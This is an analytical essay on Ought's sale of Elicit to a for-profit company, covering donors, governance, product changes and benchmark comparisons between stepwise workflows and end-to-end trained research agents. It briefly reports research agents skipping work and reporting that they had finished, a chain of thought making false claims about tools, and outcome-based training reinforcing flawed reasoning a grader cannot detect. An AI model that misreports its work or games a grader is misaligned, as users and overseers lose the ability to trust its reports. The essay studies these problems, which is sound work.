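Stuhlmüller and Byun, who had run Ought, now run the company that bought its main asset. US tax law penalizes insiders who obtain a charity's property for less than it is worth. Ought left the decision on the sale to three directors, Evans, Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, and said that none of them had a conflict of interest in the new company. Lawyers who specialize in non-profits advised them, and they had an independent valuation of the intellectual property.

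Tax filings on ProPublica show that Ought's leadership had changed shortly before. Cotton-Barratt joined the board in May 2023, and Evans replaced Stuhlmüller as chief executive in August. Ought paid none of its three directors that year, although it had paid Evans about $114,000 over the two financial years to February 2021. The directors may have had no stake in the buyer, but two of them were close to the project. Evans had been on the board from the start, and Christiano had supplied many of Ought's ideas and some of its money.

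These are sensible safeguards, but outsiders can't check the result. The board's statement omits the price, the size of Ought's stake in Elicit, and whether Ought received any cash. ProPublica's summary of that year's filing lists no income from asset sales, but that doesn't settle whether Ought received cash.

The board said it decided to sell because it thought that letting Elicit raise money and grow was the best way to pursue Ought's mission, and that the shares made the sale financially prudent for Ought.

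The second reason makes Ought's future depend on Elicit's commercial success, which is awkward for research on process supervision. If Elicit failed because customers preferred end-to-end systems, someone would have to study process-based designs without relying on customers. A non-profit like Ought would be well suited to that work, but its shares in Elicit would then be worth little.

### The donors behind Elicit

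Until the sale, donors paid for nearly everything Ought did. The contributions in its tax filings total about $13.2 million through February 2023. Ought's EA Forum profile lists the main sources as of July 2022: $5 million from the Future Fund, over $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy, nearly $800,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds.

Open Philanthropy gave Ought the first of three grants, $525,000, in 2018. Its *Ought — General Support (2020)* (2020) records the other two as $1 million over two years in November 2019 and $1,593,333 in January 2020. The last amount is slightly uncertain because Good Ventures, the foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, gives it as $1,333,333 in its own *Ought — General Support (2020)* (2020). The higher figure fits the EA Forum's total, but the forum may have copied that figure from Open Philanthropy.

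All three grants were for general support, so Ought could spend them as it liked. The reasons Open Philanthropy gave were about research. In 2018 it described deliberation and amplification (Christiano's scheme) as important and neglected approaches to AI safety, and in 2019 and 2020 it said factored cognition was relevant to alignment. A committee set the size of the 2020 grant by combining its members' judgements.

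Open Philanthropy also said in 2018 that the official in charge of the grant leaned strongly towards renewing its support if Ought's research progress looked impressive to him and the technical advisers. He considered other measures of success less important at that stage, a standard that a venture investor would be unlikely to apply to a software company.

Later funders knew about the product. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $542,000 for Ought from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, again as general support. In July 2023 the Future of Life Institute (2023), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, announced a $358,000 grant to Ought. The grant summary mentions Elicit and Ought's research to promote supervising the process of machine learning systems as well as their outcomes. Less than three months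 later, Ought announced that it had sold Elicit.

The Future Fund was the grant-making arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and it closed when FTX collapsed in November 2022. These funders' records and the board's statement don't mention the loss of the fund, Ought's largest donor, as a reason for turning to investors. Ought still had $5.7 million in net assets in February 2023, enough for nearly two more years at the rate it had been spending. But its annual spending had just risen from $1.6 million to $3.1 million, and the board wanted Elicit to grow further.

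In the year to February 2024, which included the sale, Ought spent about $250,000 more than it took in, but its net assets fell by about $3.75 million. ProPublica's summary of the accounts doesn't explain the other $3.5 million, or why income from services rose from $4,000 to $795,000 that year.

Little else has happened at Ought. In January 2026 the spin-out was still the newest item on Ought's *Updates* page. On Charity Navigator, a charity-rating site, the mission statement shown alongside Ought's 2025 filing data still describes Ought as "currently building Elicit".

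### What public benefit status requires

A charity must use its assets for its charitable purpose, whereas a public benefit corporation can also pay profits to its owners. The exact duties of the corporation's directors depend on the state where it incorporates. Elicit didn't name that state when it announced its new status.

Companies that raise venture capital usually incorporate in Delaware. Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit named in the company's charter. At least every two years, the company must report to its shareholders on how it has promoted that benefit.

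The directors have a lot of freedom in how they balance these interests. A Delaware court will normally accept a decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and chose something that a person of sound judgement could approve. Customers and the public can't sue over the balancing, and in a private company only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can. If Elicit is a Delaware company and Ought's stake is that large, Ought could in principle sue to defend the mission it handed over.

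The status therefore most helps directors who already want to put the mission ahead of some profit, because it protects them from shareholders who object. It does much less to restrain directors who have lost interest in the mission. Much also depends on how the charter words the public benefit, which the announcement doesn't quote. The announcement does say that Elicit's mission, like Ought's, is to scale up good reasoning using machine learning, starting with researchers. If the charter says something similar, a black box trained end to end could satisfy it by helping people reason well.

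### A mission that leaves the method open

In August 2022, Ought described a tension between serving Elicit's users and doing alignment research, and thought it would have a "harder time making good choices here if we were a for-profit". By September 2023, Elicit belonged to a for-profit company.

The board's statement says that Elicit will share Ought's mission of making sure that progress in machine learning can help people reach "good answers to challenging questions". It adds that keeping this ability "as advanced as technologically feasible" at all times may be important. It doesn't mention process supervision.

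The board's wording includes the first of Ought's two measures of success for Elicit, more good reasoning in the world, but not the second, a scalable system of understandable steps. The line about keeping the ability as advanced as possible also favours using the strongest models, however their developers trained them. Nothing in the notice commits the company to process supervision, but this doesn't prove that the board had given up on it. A short public notice may leave out a lot, and two of the three directors had supported the idea for years.

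Elicit says on its undated AI safety page that it uses process supervision to avoid introducing new risks, and that it prefers transparent systems made of limited components to large black-box models. It promises to break tasks down in ways people can understand and to supervise reasoning steps directly. An earlier version of the page named "pioneering process supervision" as one of Elicit's two main effects on AI safety, alongside improving epistemics, or how well people form beliefs.

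The page also differs slightly on how Elicit would influence the field. In 2022 Ought hoped that other developers would copy Elicit's design out of self-interest. On the newer page, Elicit expects users to learn that they can demand transparency and control, companies to learn how to provide them, and the laboratories that make the underlying models to support both groups. It expects this to happen through a mixture of demonstrations, regulation, self-regulation and argument. The product's role is more modest in this account, since the laboratories no longer have to adopt its design themselves. The account is also harder to test, because Elicit could be one of many influences on what users demand.

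Stuhlmüller still worries about the pull of commercial measures. He told The Cognitive Revolution in June 2026 that a company that only tried to increase its user numbers would probably fail to improve how people and AI systems reason, so Elicit has to plan carefully to do so in the short time it has. This suggests that the tension Ought described in 2022 remains, though it doesn't show how often Elicit puts commercial measures ahead of its mission.

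### Investors, users and prices

Elicit announced a first funding round of $9 million along with its change of status. Fifty Years, a fund that invests in technology based on new science and engineering, led the round. Four other investment firms and several individuals also invested, including the co-founders of GitHub and Dropbox, a former chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Elicit also listed OpenAI among the companies whose researchers used the product. People at Google and OpenAI, two of the organizations Ought most wanted to influence, therefore knew Elicit as investors or users.

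In February 2025 Elicit raised another $22 million at a $100 million valuation, in a Series A round (usually a start-up's first large one) led by the venture firms Spark Capital and Footwork. This brought the total from its two rounds to $31 million, more than twice what donors had given Ought by February 2024. In its announcement, Elicit said it would apply the "transparency and systematicity" of its literature reviews to decisions outside academic research. It called the next few years critical because AI could reshape the world economy as early as 2027, while institutions lack the tools to gather evidence systematically and make decisions under uncertainty. The pitch to investors was about qualities a customer would notice, and the announcement doesn't mention how the models were trained.

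Monthly users rose from about 10,000 in August 2022 to more than 200,000 in September 2023, doubling roughly every three months. The next doubling, to 400,000 in early 2025, took about 17 months. Rival products could explain the slowdown, but so could the limited number of people who regularly read scientific papers. All of these figures come from Ought and Elicit, and they include free users. Neither funding announcement includes revenue figures, so the announcements don't show whether Elicit makes money from the product.

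In 2022, while asking individual researchers for donations, Ought suggested that it might one day launch more commercial spin-off products or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use a service directly. Organizations could have used the API to run Elicit on their own documents. Ought later spun off Elicit itself. Elicit now has an API, and The Cognitive Revolution links to its documentation.

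Anyone can still use a limited version of Elicit for free. According to Elicit's guide to its plans, this version includes unlimited search across more than 138 million papers, as well as unlimited summaries and chat with papers. It also includes two automated research reports a month, but limits tables of extracted data to two columns. CostBench's *Elicit Pricing 2026* (2026), a comparison of software prices, lists monthly prices of $49 for the Pro plan and $229 per user for Scale, the team plan, when billed annually. Larger organizations negotiate their own prices.

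Elicit limits the number of columns free users get in its table, where early users could most easily compare papers and check details one at a time. Each extra column requires a model to answer another question about every paper, so the company has good reason to charge for it. But free users now get less of the careful, step-by-step extraction that Ought most wanted to spread.

### Who needs the process?

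Elicit's customers are the best available evidence on whether people will pay to check an AI system's work. Byun described three groups of customers to The Cognitive Revolution. The largest is academics and other individuals who want a fast but solid synthesis of the literature. The second wants to do systematic reviews, which use explicit rules to decide which studies to include and extract the same information from each one. The third is the life sciences industry. The interview's introduction says Elicit works with seven of the top 20 companies in that industry.

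Drug companies have strong reasons to care about process. Early in development, their biologists may want to rank thousands of genes or other possible drug targets by the same criteria. Later, other teams need evidence for every claim they make to regulators and whoever pays for the drug. Even when an answer is probably right, they need to show how they reached it because someone else will ask.

For these customers, the product strategy seems to work as Ought hoped, since transparency is part of what they are buying. Byun said that Elicit's real distinction is "trust at scale", and that for lighter uses it is mostly catching up with other products. So the biggest group probably cares least about the process behind an answer, although it does value citations. A system could meet both groups' needs by being transparent only where a customer has to justify a decision. That would be a smaller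 success than Ought imagined in 2022, when it wanted process-based design to become the normal way to build advanced AI.

Elicit has also expanded beyond academic papers. Its agents can consult company filings and other web sources, because decisions about drugs often depend on commercial facts or on news too recent for a journal. This wider range of sources makes evidence harder to judge. In 2022 Elicit couldn't assess which studies were trustworthy and left that to the user. Researchers can now set their own standards, such as excluding case studies or requiring a sample of 1,000 people, but Byun acknowledged that the agent can still only roughly judge which sources are better. She wants Elicit to attach a level of confidence to each claim, so that readers can tell well-established results from those on which studies conflict.

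### From fixed steps to agents that write them

The company kept to literature review for longer than Ought had planned. Stuhlmüller recalled that in mid-2024 Elicit offered paper search and summaries. Over roughly the next year it added a systematic review feature with five steps: search, summarize, screen, extract and write. Elicit fixed their order and the user supplied the question and criteria, so the feature was still close to the process-based design of 2022.

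In March or April 2025, Elicit began rebuilding its product around agents, models that plan their own work and use tools to do it. An agent could handle many more kinds of questions than a fixed series of steps could, but it might skip some of the work and report that it had finished, as the agents did in Stuhlmüller's test with the 100 papers on a cancer drug.

Elicit designed a small programming language for research. The agent plans by writing a program in this language, which Elicit's software then runs. Suppose a user asks which of 10,000 papers report liver damage. The agent might write a program that screens every paper for relevance, extracts the reported side effects from the relevant ones, and sends the results to a writing step. Each screening or extraction is a separate call to a model. The agent can't quietly stop after the first 50 papers, because the software works through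 the list.

Byun said this ensures that document number 9,999 goes through the same process as document number 5. The guarantee is valuable, but it covers only whether each step runs, and a model can still misread a paper during a step. If the extraction is right 98% of the time, the results for 10,000 papers will contain about 200 mistakes even if every step runs. Byun also said that customers want every item to be right, and a guarantee about execution can't ensure that.

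She claimed that no other model could guarantee this. Stuhlmüller had been more cautious a few minutes earlier, saying he thought Anthropic had recently launched a workflow feature with similar properties. If so, the language may not distinguish Elicit from its competitors for long.

The rebuild also changed who designs the process. Ought's developers had written the placebo program by thinking about how a careful person would reason, then inspecting where the program failed. Now a model chooses the steps for each question, as Ought had expected would eventually happen. People designed the operations it can choose from, so each step still has a purpose that someone can state. But unless users check the plan, they rely on the model's judgement to combine the steps sensibly.

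### What users can still inspect

Elicit is a clear example of composition, since a program still calls models on separate subtasks. Users can also inspect some of its work. They can see the sources behind its claims, and in a systematic review they can set the screening rules and compare what Elicit extracted from each paper. They can see much less of what happens inside a model call. Stuhlmüller pointed out that OpenAI doesn't normally show developers its models' reasoning, and he was unsure how far anyone could trust such reasoning.

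He thinks an agent's tool calls, its requests to search or open documents, are better evidence. If an agent makes a claim about a study's methods but never opened the methods section, a reviewer knows the claim has no proper basis. This check is weaker than what Ought originally wanted, because it can show that the agent missed something essential but not that it reasoned correctly about what it read.

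The founders have also become less attached to going through every step. Byun said that one lesson from ICE, Ought's tool for debugging compositions, was that retracing a long process in order is inefficient and doesn't scale. She would rather have independent checks, such as whether the claims are consistent with each other and how much a conclusion changes when its inputs change. This is a partial concession to Ivan Vendrov, who in 2022 doubted that people could keep a complicated process-based system safe just because they understood its parts.

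Stuhlmüller suggested that an answer could carry a "certificate" that the right reasoning had been done. In mathematics, a formal proof already serves this purpose, since a computer can check it however the proof was found. For less exact subjects, a certificate might include citations, a list of what the system considered, and an account of how the conclusion would change with different evidence. He called this a very underdeveloped field. A certificate would let people check the reasoning behind an answer without having supervised the process that produced it, so it would also work for a system trained end to end.

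Some answers still need a record of how the system reached them. If someone asks whether any paper refutes a claim, a system can prove that one does by producing it. If the system finds none, it has to show that its search would have found such a paper if one existed. Stuhlmüller expects questions like this to stay difficult for general models for a while, and they are common in drug safety and systematic reviews. This gives process supervision a clear commercial use, though narrower than checking all of an AI system's reasoning.

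Elicit is also trying to let people inspect a system's knowledge. Stuhlmüller gave the example of running several reviews for a friend with cancer, which left around 5,000 relevant papers after filtering. He doubted that a model could reason coherently about all of them at once. He would rather it built a "world model", a structured record of what the evidence implies, kept outside the language model. Depending on the question, this might be a diagram of causes, a spreadsheet or a database. People could read it, correct it and ask what would happen under a different treatment. Records may contradict each other, and he said that Elicit hadn't solved this.

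### Dependence on other laboratories

Elicit's steps still run mostly on other laboratories' models, as they did in 2022. Stuhlmüller said in a 2026 interview that Elicit still does some fine-tuning, mainly to run large jobs more efficiently and seldom to give a model new abilities. Elicit isn't building a large model of its own, so it depends on models that other developers trained on outcomes. The interview's introduction mentions Google's Gemini as one of the models Elicit uses. Elicit also depends on AI for its own programming. A system called The Line delivers 30 to 50 code changes a week.

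This is hard to reconcile with the company's stated preference, on its safety page, for limited components over large black boxes. Elicit gives a model a limited task, but that model may be as large and opaque as any on the market. Stuhlmüller's 2022 argument about the safety of smaller models doesn't apply to a frontier model, even one that is only extracting a number from a table. The narrow task still helps, because Elicit can test the extraction separately and limit what the model sees.

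Depending on suppliers also complicates the experiment Ought wanted to run, because Elicit improves when the models do, and its customers can't easily tell how much of the gain came from its process. The suppliers also sell their own research tools and can train away weaknesses that Elicit's software exists to correct. Stuhlmüller thinks they put little effort into evaluating process, which would leave Elicit more room, but he was speculating about companies whose training he can't observe.

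### How the 2022 roadmap turned out

Elicit has followed roughly the order of Ought's 2022 plan, but more slowly.

| Planned for | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Become the best literature review assistant and demonstrate complex reasoning through decomposition | Partly met: use grew quickly, but the January 2023 tests were of fairly simple tasks |
| 2023 | Automate many other research workflows | Missed: search and summaries were still the main product in mid-2024 |
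| 2024 | Let users automate their own workflows | Late: the rebuild around agents that write workflows began in spring 2025 |
| 2025 onwards | Help with any task involving evidence, arguments, plans or decisions | Partly met: Elicit supports some business decisions, but its customers are mainly researchers and life sciences companies |

The dates were ambitious for an organization of ten people, so missing them is only weak evidence about process-based systems. How Elicit reached the later stages is more informative. Ought had wanted a typed instruction to be enough to set up a new step, and Elicit has come close, because an agent can now write a workflow on request. This became possible mainly because other laboratories had trained much more capable models on outcomes. Elicit's contribution was to make those models follow the workflow they had written.

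The gap is widest in the planning part of the roadmap. Stuhlmüller said he finds the models "surprisingly useless" for Elicit's strategy, even when they can read his email and internal messages. They collect the facts well, but they don't seem to form a coherent picture of the company, and they change their estimates when someone raises a consideration an expert would already have accounted for.

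## Elicit compared with research agents trained end to end

Ought's strategy depended first on showing that a composed system could do work people want done as well as a system trained end to end. In its early years Elicit had little competition. That changed on 2 February 2025, when OpenAI released deep research, an agent in ChatGPT that spends 5 to 30 minutes searching the web and writes a report with citations. Perplexity, a search company, has a similar agent, and Google has also invested in such agents. OpenAI built its agent for people who do intensive research in fields such as science, policy and finance, so it competes directly with Elicit.

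### How the agents learn to do research

OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) explains that the agent runs on a version of o3, one of the company's reasoning models, and that OpenAI trained this version with end-to-end reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), some of the tasks had known answers, while others were open-ended and came with a grading rubric. The model searched, clicked, scrolled, read files and ran Python code until it produced a response. Another model graded the response against the known answer or the rubric, and training reinforced the behaviour that earned high grades.

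*SFR-DeepResearch* (2025) describes how another team trained a single research agent end to end, using a modified form of REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992. In its basic form, REINFORCE adjusts the model's parameters θ after each attempt as follows:

change in θ ∝ *R* × [∇log π(*a*₁ | *h*₁) + … + ∇log π(*a*ₙ | *h*ₙ)]

Here *a*ₜ is the action the model took at step *t*, such as a search, *h*ₜ is everything it had seen by then, and π is the probability it gave to that action. Each term in the brackets is the adjustment that would make one action more likely. A single grade *R* for the whole attempt multiplies every term. If an agent takes 40 actions and writes an excellent report, training reinforces all 40, including a pointless search and a harmless misreading of a paper. Over thousands of tasks, habits that lower the grade fade, but a careless habit can survive if the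 grader can't detect it in the finished report. OpenAI's algorithm may differ from this one, but it also graded responses.

If Elicit's fixed workflow of early 2025 rejected too many papers, its developers could fix the screening step. An agent trained end to end has no separate screening step to fix, and it may not keep everything it has read. When the agent in *SFR-DeepResearch* runs out of memory, it has to select important information and discard the rest, so it can lose a relevant study after finding it.

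### OpenAI's case against fixed workflows

Josh Tobin, one of the leads on deep research, had tried composition himself. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, an interview from about three weeks after the launch, he described building agents at a start-up as graphs of operations. A person defined the overall sequence, and language models made decisions at some points in it. Prototypes were quick to make this way, but they soon failed in real use because nobody could anticipate every situation. The models also made poor decisions because they had not been trained to make those particular ones.

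Tobin's general lesson was that "you get what you optimize for", so developers should optimize directly for the result they want. Ought drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise. Some of the weaknesses OpenAI listed at launch are the kind Ought worried about. The agent could struggle to tell authoritative information from rumours, and it often failed to convey uncertainty. These faults are hard to notice in a fluent report. OpenAI didn't attribute them to the training method.

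Isa Fulford, the other lead, made an exception for very specific and predictable workflows, which matters for Elicit. She told Sequoia Capital that a human-designed graph makes a lot of sense for them, and that end-to-end training is better for tasks with many unusual cases. Tobin also said that firm rules, such as never touching a certain database, belong in human-written code. A systematic review is about as predictable as research gets, because its authors normally fix the procedure before they begin, but most other research is much less predictable.

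Some people who worried about AI safety had hoped that composition would be easier. In a LessWrong discussion, *OpenAI releases deep research agent*, one commenter called the launch "modestly bad news" because they hadn't been sure that companies would train agents end to end on whole tasks. In OpenAI's headline result, deep research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, compared with 9.1% for OpenAI's earlier o1 model. One objection in the discussion was that this showed little about the training, because deep research could browse and run code while the other models had to answer without tools. A reply pointed out that teaching the model to use tools was much of the purpose of the training.

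### Elicit and its rivals on the same questions

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), provides the most useful comparison. One of the tests requires long, referenced answers to 100 computer science questions. Language models use rubrics to grade whether each answer includes the relevant points and whether its citations support its claims. The simplest system in the comparison is a ReAct agent, a general-purpose loop in which a model repeatedly decides what to do, calls a tool and reads the result.

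| System | Underlying models | Score (out of 100) | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asta Scholar QA (Ai2's specialized workflow) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7 | $0.13 |
| Asta Scholar QA | GPT-5 | 85.9 | $1.10 |
| Elicit | Not listed | 85.5 | Not listed |
| SciSpace Deep Review | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.6 | Not listed |
| ReAct agent | GPT-5 | 79.8 | $0.37 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | o3 and o4-mini research versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4 | $1.80 |
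| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | Perplexity's own model, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.3 | $0.42 |
| ReAct agent | o3 | 66.4 | $0.28 |

On this task, Elicit beat OpenAI's agent, a leading agent trained end to end, by about six points. That gap is well outside the margins of error, which were roughly 1.5 points on each score. Bragg and colleagues attribute the high scores of Elicit, SciSpace and Asta Scholar QA to their citations. Elicit therefore did better on a quality that Ought cared about, whether a reader can trace a claim to evidence that supports it.

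The result has some limits. Ai2 wrote the test and built the top-scoring system, although it worked with outside developers, including Elicit, to measure their products fairly. All the questions were about computer science, but the customers with the strongest reasons to care about process are in medicine and drug development. Elicit also used its own search engine, so better access to papers may explain part of its lead.

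### The same models underneath

A bigger problem is that the results don't identify the models Elicit used, so it could have won because of its step-by-step process, its search engine or a better model. And since Elicit mostly runs on other laboratories' outcome-trained models, even a clear win would show only that dividing such models' work into steps helps, not that a system could work without outcome-based training.

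The results for Ai2's own workflow are more informative, because Bragg and colleagues ran it and the ReAct agent with the same model, GPT-5, and the same collection of papers. The workflow scored 85.9 and the agent 79.8, though the workflow cost about three times as much. This comparison is close to the test needed to evaluate Ought's argument. Another Ai2 workflow, built to find papers, outscored the ReAct agent on a set of difficult searches despite using weaker models. It scored 39.7 with Gemini 2 Flash and GPT-4o, while the agent scored 26.4 with the newer GPT-5.

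But better models helped the simple agent much more than they helped the workflow. With o3, the ReAct agent scored about 21 points below the best version of Asta Scholar QA. With GPT-5 and no redesign, it scored about 8 points below. Asta Scholar QA scored slightly lower with GPT-5 than with two other models. Bragg and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5 for ReAct-style loops, leaving it less able to adapt to other designs. If so, and if the trend continues, they expect "diminishing value in application-specific workflows". This is a guess, but they build such workflows themselves and have no obvious interest in understating their value.

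By the following spring, general agents had overtaken Ai2's composed system on the benchmark overall. Ai2's *AstaBench update* (April 2026) reports 58.0% for a ReAct agent running Claude Opus 4.7. Asta v0, which passes each task to one of several specialized agents, had scored 53.0% the previous year. The comparison favours the ReAct agent because Asta v0 used older models. The overall score covers coding, data analysis and complete research projects as well as understanding the literature, which is Elicit's main business. Top scores rose a lot in coding and complete projects but only moderately in understanding the literature. The evidence therefore suggests that specialized workflows led on literature questions in 2025, but it is much less clear that they have led since.

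### Elicit's accuracy in systematic reviews

A systematic review is supposed to find nearly all the relevant papers, whereas a few good ones are usually enough to answer a question well. In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, Lau and Golder (2025) tested whether Elicit could meet the standard for a systematic review. In February and March 2025 they gave Elicit Pro the questions behind four existing reviews, two on public health and two on medical treatments. Elicit selected the 500 papers it rated most relevant to each question, then screened them against criteria that the researchers had adjusted to match the original review.

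Lau and Golder mainly measured sensitivity, the share of eligible studies that a search finds. Elicit averaged 39.5%, compared with 94.5% for the original reviews. They give at least 90% as the standard for a systematic review.

Their counts also show where Elicit lost the studies:

| Review | Known eligible studies | Among Elicit's 500 papers | Left after screening | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
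| Harms of vaping | 58 | 27 | 16 | 27.6% |
| Physical activity programmes | 51 | 24 | 13 | 25.5% |
| Drugs in fertility treatment | 52 | 40 | 36 | 69.2% |
| Breast reconstruction | 45 | 24 | 16 | 35.6% |

Of the 125 studies that Elicit missed, the search failed to retrieve 91 and the screening wrongly rejected 34. Perfect human screening would have raised average sensitivity only to about 56%. Most of the 91 were in Semantic Scholar, the database Elicit searched, so Lau and Golder blame Elicit's searching more than its access to papers. Selecting the right text had also been the weak point in Ought's 2023 tests.

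Written screening criteria help only if the model applies them consistently, and Elicit did not always do so. It accepted nine studies from before 2015 although the criteria excluded them. It also retrieved the same paper twice and gave the copies different scores, so one passed and the other failed.

The gap between Elicit and the original reviews is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. Lau and Golder counted a study as eligible if it was in the original review or if Elicit had found it and it met the criteria. Studies that both methods missed don't appear in the count, which makes the original searches look more complete than they were. Elicit found 11 eligible studies that the original reviewers had missed, some in journals that the usual medical databases don't cover. Its precision, the share of selected papers that were eligible, averaged 41.8%, compared with 7.55% for the original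 searches. That comparison unfairly favours Elicit, though, because Lau and Golder measured Elicit's precision after screening and the original searches' precision before it.

Elicit may have improved. In a test from April 2023, Bernard and colleagues found that it retrieved 3 of the 17 studies in one review, or 17.6%. By the same measure, it retrieved between 24% and 67% in 2025. The reviews were different, so this is weak evidence of progress. Lau and Golder didn't test data extraction, and Elicit has changed a lot since they ran their searches.

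They also didn't give their questions to a general research agent, so their results can't show that one would have done better. Other evidence suggests that agents struggle with this kind of work too. Princeton's *SciConBench* takes more than 9,000 questions from Cochrane reviews, which are among the most rigorous in medicine, and asks models with search tools to reach a conclusion. It blocks access to the review itself, so that a model has to combine the evidence instead of looking up the answer. The benchmark then splits the model's conclusion and the experts' conclusion into separate facts and compares them. The score combines precision *P* (how much of what the model wrote was right) and recall *R* (how much of the experts' conclusion it covered):

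F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The best agent in the original paper scored 0.337 out of 1. Many of the models' conclusions also contradicted the experts on at least one fact. Newer models may do better. In practice an agent could also often read the published review, but people commission a new review because no good one exists.

### Finding a mistake in each kind of system

The fertility review shows that a user can trace lost studies to the stage where Elicit lost them. On 7 March 2025, Lau and Golder asked Elicit to evaluate the effectiveness and safety of vasodilators, drugs that widen blood vessels, in women having fertility treatment. Elicit lost 16 of the 52 eligible studies, 12 in the search and four in screening.

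A reviewer could have recovered the four studies that Elicit rejected. Elicit produces a spreadsheet with a row for each of the 500 papers and a column for each criterion, along with its reasons. It rejected one trial partly because the paper didn't break down the types of pregnancy. A reviewer who finds this too strict can overrule it and look for other papers that failed for the same reason. But the 12 studies that the search missed, seven of which were in Semantic Scholar, have no rows, and Elicit doesn't show the full query behind its selection. A reviewer would find them only by searching elsewhere or already knowing about them.

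Suppose the reviewer gives the same question to deep research. This half of the example is hypothetical and relies on OpenAI's description of the product. While the agent works, a sidebar lists its sources and summarizes its steps. Since February 2026, users have also been able to interrupt it and restrict its searches to sites they trust. Some minutes later it delivers a report that doesn't mention a certain trial. The agent may never have found the trial, or it may have seen the title and moved on, read the paper and judged it ineligible, or read it and left it out. The list of sources can help narrow down the reason, but the agent isn't required to produce a decision on each paper for the reviewer to check.

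The summary of the agent's steps is only a rough guide. At launch, a second model wrote it from the agent's chain of thought, and OpenAI reported that testers had found cases where the chain of thought included false claims about which tools the agent could use. The reviewer could ask for a table of every trial the agent considered, with a reason for each exclusion, and the agent would probably produce one. But its software doesn't guarantee that the table is complete or that the reasons are the ones the agent acted on.

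A wrong number is easier to find in Elicit than in deep research when the number goes into a calculation. If a trial reported 18 live births and the system wrote 28, a reviewer can catch the error in either system, because Elicit links the table cell to its source and deep research can cite the specific passage it used. But if the deep research agent combines 30 trials and reports only the average, the reviewer has to get the 30 inputs before checking any of them. In Elicit's workflow they are already in a table, and two people can check the column independently.

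Elicit's main advantage in this example is its record of the papers it rejected. But the record begins only after the search, which had already failed to find most of the missing studies.

### Elicit's own test of its search

Elicit has since updated its search. In 2026 it ran its own test of the updated version on BioASQ, a benchmark in which biomedical experts write questions and list papers sufficient to answer them, and published the code and results. Across 5,486 questions, Elicit found an average of 60.3% of the listed papers in its first 50 results and 70.8% in its first 200. The next-best system, a keyword search of the database OpenAlex, found 47.4% and 63.0%.

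These figures aren't comparable with Lau and Golder's, because BioASQ lists enough papers to answer each question, while a systematic review must find every relevant paper. Elicit's test also compared it with search engines rather than research agents. An agent can read its first results, notice an unfamiliar term and search again, so its final list may be much better than the results of any single search. The test shows that Elicit has a strong search engine, but it doesn't compare a stepwise workflow with end-to-end training.

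### Who will pay for a traceable procedure

Systematic reviewers have a practical reason to pay for a traceable procedure. The main guides to their work, including the Cochrane Handbook and the PRISMA reporting guidelines, require a search that others can inspect and repeat. A correct list of studies doesn't meet that standard unless the reviewer also explains how the search produced it. Health bodies such as NICE, which issues clinical guidelines in England, rely on systematic reviews.

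Elicit only partly meets this demand. Lau and Golder praise its screening for showing its criteria and reasons, which they consider an advantage over many other AI tools. But they conclude that Elicit can't be the main search method for a systematic review, however accurate it is, because it doesn't disclose its complete search strategy. They recommend it for preliminary searches, estimating the cost of a review and finding extra studies after a traditional search. Customers who buy it for those purposes are paying mostly for speed and wide coverage, which a general agent can also offer.

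Outside such fields, there is little sign that people want more than citations. Lau and Golder mention a 2023 survey of 323 graduate nursing students, in which 26% preferred Elicit to two standard medical databases, and 38.8% of that group named its ease of use as a top strength. Tobin told Sequoia Capital that deep research can give people about 90% of what they would have found on their own in hours or days. That is plenty for someone choosing a car, as one of the interviewers had used it to do. A general agent with good citations will often be enough for people who, unlike drug companies, don't have to justify their decisions to a regulator.

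Elicit now also sells to users of general agents. It offers its search through its API and through MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, and describes agents using the search to gather evidence on drug targets and safety. OpenAI's deep research has accepted MCP connections since February 2026, so a customer could use Elicit's search inside an agent that OpenAI trained end to end. The agent would decide when to search and what to do with the results.

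## Whether the large laboratories adopted process supervision

OpenAI trained its deep research agent end to end, and the agent became one of Elicit's main competitors in 2025. Less than two years earlier, OpenAI had published some of the strongest evidence for process supervision. DeepMind and Anthropic had tested related ideas around the same time, so for a while the large laboratories seemed to be moving towards part of Ought's approach. Most of this work concerned feedback on the steps of one model's reasoning, though Anthropic also tested decomposition.

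### DeepMind's comparison on school mathematics

Seven months after Ought's essay, DeepMind published the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a task in ordinary language. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a dataset of school word problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems the model got wrong, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems where the reasoning contained a wrong step. Trace error interested them because checking the answer can't reveal it.

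In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time, and the task is to work out how many masks he uses in two days. A model trained on final answers gave the right number, 12, but its reasoning included the statement "there are 2 days in a day".

Uesato and colleagues' most process-based method trained the model to imitate solutions written by people. Their most outcome-based method, STaR, trained the model on those of its own solutions that ended in the right answer. They also trained reward models, which score solutions so that a program can choose among 96 attempts at the same problem. Outcome reward models are trained to predict whether a solution reached the right answer, while process reward models are trained to predict whether the steps so far are correct, which requires people to read the steps. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each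 of 1,560 solutions, giving 9,856 step labels.

| Model trained on | How the program chose a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

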